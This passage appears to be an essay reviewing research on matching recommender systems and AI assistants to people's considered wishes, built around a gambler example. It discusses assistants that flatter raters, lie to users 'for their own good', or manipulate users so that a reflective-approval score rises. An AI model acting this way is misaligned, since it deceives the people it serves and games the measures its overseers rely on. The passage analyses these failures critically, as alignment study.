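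In February 2023, Milli, Carroll and colleagues collected the first ten tweets that Twitter's algorithm would have shown each of 806 users, along with the ten latest tweets from accounts the user followed (*Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media*, 2025). The algorithm ranked tweets by how likely the user was to react to them or linger over them. For each tweet, the researchers asked the user whether they wanted to see tweets like it.

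Users liked the algorithm's choices very slightly more overall, by 0.06 standard deviations, but for political tweets they liked its choices less, by 0.18. The algorithm's political tweets expressed much more anger (0.75 standard deviations), and its tweets made users feel worse about their political opponents. So clicks were a fair guide to what people said they wanted on most subjects, but a poor one on politics.

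Milli and colleagues then re-ranked each user's roughly twenty tweets by the user's own answers. The top ten were less angry and less partisan than the algorithm's selection, almost entirely because they included fewer tweets from the other side and less abuse of the user's own side. Abuse of the other side stayed about as common as before, because users still approved of insults to their opponents when they had time to consider each tweet. The re-ranking was only a simulation, and with so few tweets to choose from, it might have missed civil tweets from opponents that users would have welcomed.

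Some companies already use answers of this kind. At a workshop cited by Milli and colleagues, 18 experts from seven platforms agreed that many platforms use survey answers in their rankings, and that doing so can keep users coming back. But people answer surveys far less often than they click, so clicks still dominate the rankings. Milli and colleagues also cite an experiment in which Piccardi's team moved hostile posts lower in people's Twitter feeds without reducing how much those people liked and shared posts.

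### Proposals from 2025 and 2026

We learn little about how someone wants to live from a quick answer about a single tweet. Kanwal and Tran (2026), in *Constructive Alignment*, doubt that people have a fixed set of preferences to ask about. They think a person has short-term wants, practical goals, commitments that are part of his identity and more general values, all of which change with experience. They would therefore judge a system by how people's preferences develop while they use it, and by whether people endorse those changes on reflection. By this standard, an assistant for the bettor would do well if he approved, a year later, of how his evenings had changed, because by then he would know what he had given up, which he didn't know when he clicked.

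An assistant can also help people reflect by talking to them. In *Full-Stack Alignment*, Edelman, Tan and colleagues (2025) give the example of an assistant that learns that a user asking about health means vitality and joy, where another system might have tried to maximize her lifespan. Similarly, a few questions about what the bettor would miss could bring up his brother. But the questions may influence the answers. Kanwal and Tran point out that people view a medical treatment more favourably when told how many patients survive than when told how many die, although the odds are the same.

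More broadly, Edelman and colleagues propose replacing preferences with "thick models of value", which record why a person cares about something and how it connects with other things he cares about. A ranking of preferences treats an impulse purchase, a response to social pressure, an addiction and a lifelong commitment alike. Some economists leave out suspect choices, but Edelman and colleagues object that they can't identify these choices from the ranking and have to rely on outside judgments about what is good for people. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) also rejects the assumption that preferences are basic.

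A thick model might record that the bettor values calling his brother as part of being close to his family, and that betting gives him an excuse to call. Such a model needs a test for what to include, and Edelman and colleagues want the test to separate what most people would recognize as legitimate values, such as love and community, from tastes, fads and addictions. In 1955 that test would have excluded a gay man's love for his partner. Edelman and colleagues say that thick models respect many visions of a good life, and concede that the work is still mostly theoretical, with few systems in use.

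Kazeev and Phan (2026) argue in *Position* that AI should follow people's aspirations rather than their flaws. People say they want honest and accurate systems, but when they rate individual answers they tend to reward agreement and flattery. Systems trained on these ratings therefore learn to flatter. Kazeev and Phan want developers to aim for competence, judged by results, within fixed limits of accuracy, honesty and lawfulness. For example, a business plan should lead to a successful business, whether or not it pleases the person who asked for it.

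Kazeev and Phan made honesty a limit rather than one aim among others, because a system designed only to get results would learn to lie to people for their own good. Patients may stick to a treatment better if they are overconfident in it, and runners may train harder if they overestimate their chances. Such a system might tell the bettor that he has lost twice as much as he really has, which Kazeev and Phan would forbid even if it made him stop.

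Their proposal does less to separate quirks from values than its slogan suggests. They say that the user's goal determines which results count, but the bettor's goal is what we are trying to find out. He could want a profit, an exciting evening or a life without gambling, and an honest and competent assistant could help with any of these. The limits also don't simply follow from what people approve of. Kazeev and Phan cite an estimate that roughly 30% of adults worldwide think children need physical punishment, and they don't want AI to defer to such views. Many of these adults presumably still hold the view after reflecting on it.

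They expect critics to say that the limits themselves come from one culture. They answer that accuracy depends on the facts and competence on results, not on what a population prefers. This is a good reason to prefer an accurate assistant, but the assistant can't use it to work out how much an exciting evening is worth to the bettor.

### Endorsement that the system produced

Any system judged by people's approval may be able to change what they approve of. Suppose a company scores an assistant for gamblers by how many users are glad, after a year, of how it influenced them. If the assistant helps them stop gambling, 60 out of 100 are glad, but if it persuades them that a full life includes a bet every night, 90 are. The assistant scores higher by persuading them, and the persuaded users would sincerely say that they had thought it over.

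A system can change what people want without anyone intending it. In the model described in *Influence of Recommender Systems on Users* (2024), algorithms that push certain items aggressively cause users to prefer an increasingly narrow set of items. Kanwal and Tran also cite evidence that people come to value an option more after choosing it, mostly when their original preference was weak or uncertain. So if an assistant steered an undecided man towards betting or towards staying in, he might approve of the result either way.

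Armstrong tries to avoid the problem by counting only the opinions a person would form without undue influence from the software. His bacon lover hasn't thought about liposuction. She will oppose it if the description she hears begins "lazy people can cheat by", and favour it if the description begins "efficient people can optimise by". Software that can predict both reactions could get either answer by choosing the description. Armstrong admits that he hasn't yet defined which influences are undue, and calls this a critical problem.

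Kazeev and Phan's limit on dishonesty would rule out invented losses and false promises. It would probably allow the two descriptions of liposuction, which change this woman's mind through framing alone, because Kazeev and Phan let an honest system choose its framing and emphasis, as a good doctor does.

A designer could instead try to leave people's preferences as they were. *Preference Dynamics Under Personalized Recommendations* (2022) presents an algorithm that, in a mathematical model, chooses a mix of content that keeps a person's initial preferences roughly unchanged, provided the available content is varied enough. This would prevent a betting firm from gradually turning a casual user into an addict. But the bettor already has an urge he would like to lose, and the algorithm would preserve it.

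Kanwal and Tran think systems can't avoid influencing people, so designers have to decide which kinds of influence are acceptable. They observe that public health campaigns deliberately try to change smokers' preferences, and few people call that manipulation. Edelman and colleagues want to distinguish changes in values that a person would endorse after further deliberation from changes caused by outside pressure or manipulation. That is the right distinction to aim for, but thoroughly persuaded gamblers, like people who have been brainwashed, might still approve of their new values after deliberating.

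It would help to collect some of the evidence before the assistant has influenced anyone, or from people it never influenced. The bettor could say in advance which ways of changing his mind he would accept, perhaps allowing accurate figures about his losses but not a year of stories about happy gamblers. The company could compare its users with similar gamblers who had no assistant. A large difference wouldn't prove manipulation, because good advice changes minds too. But someone could then tell the users exactly how the assistant had changed their minds, including what it had withheld, and see how many were still glad of the change.
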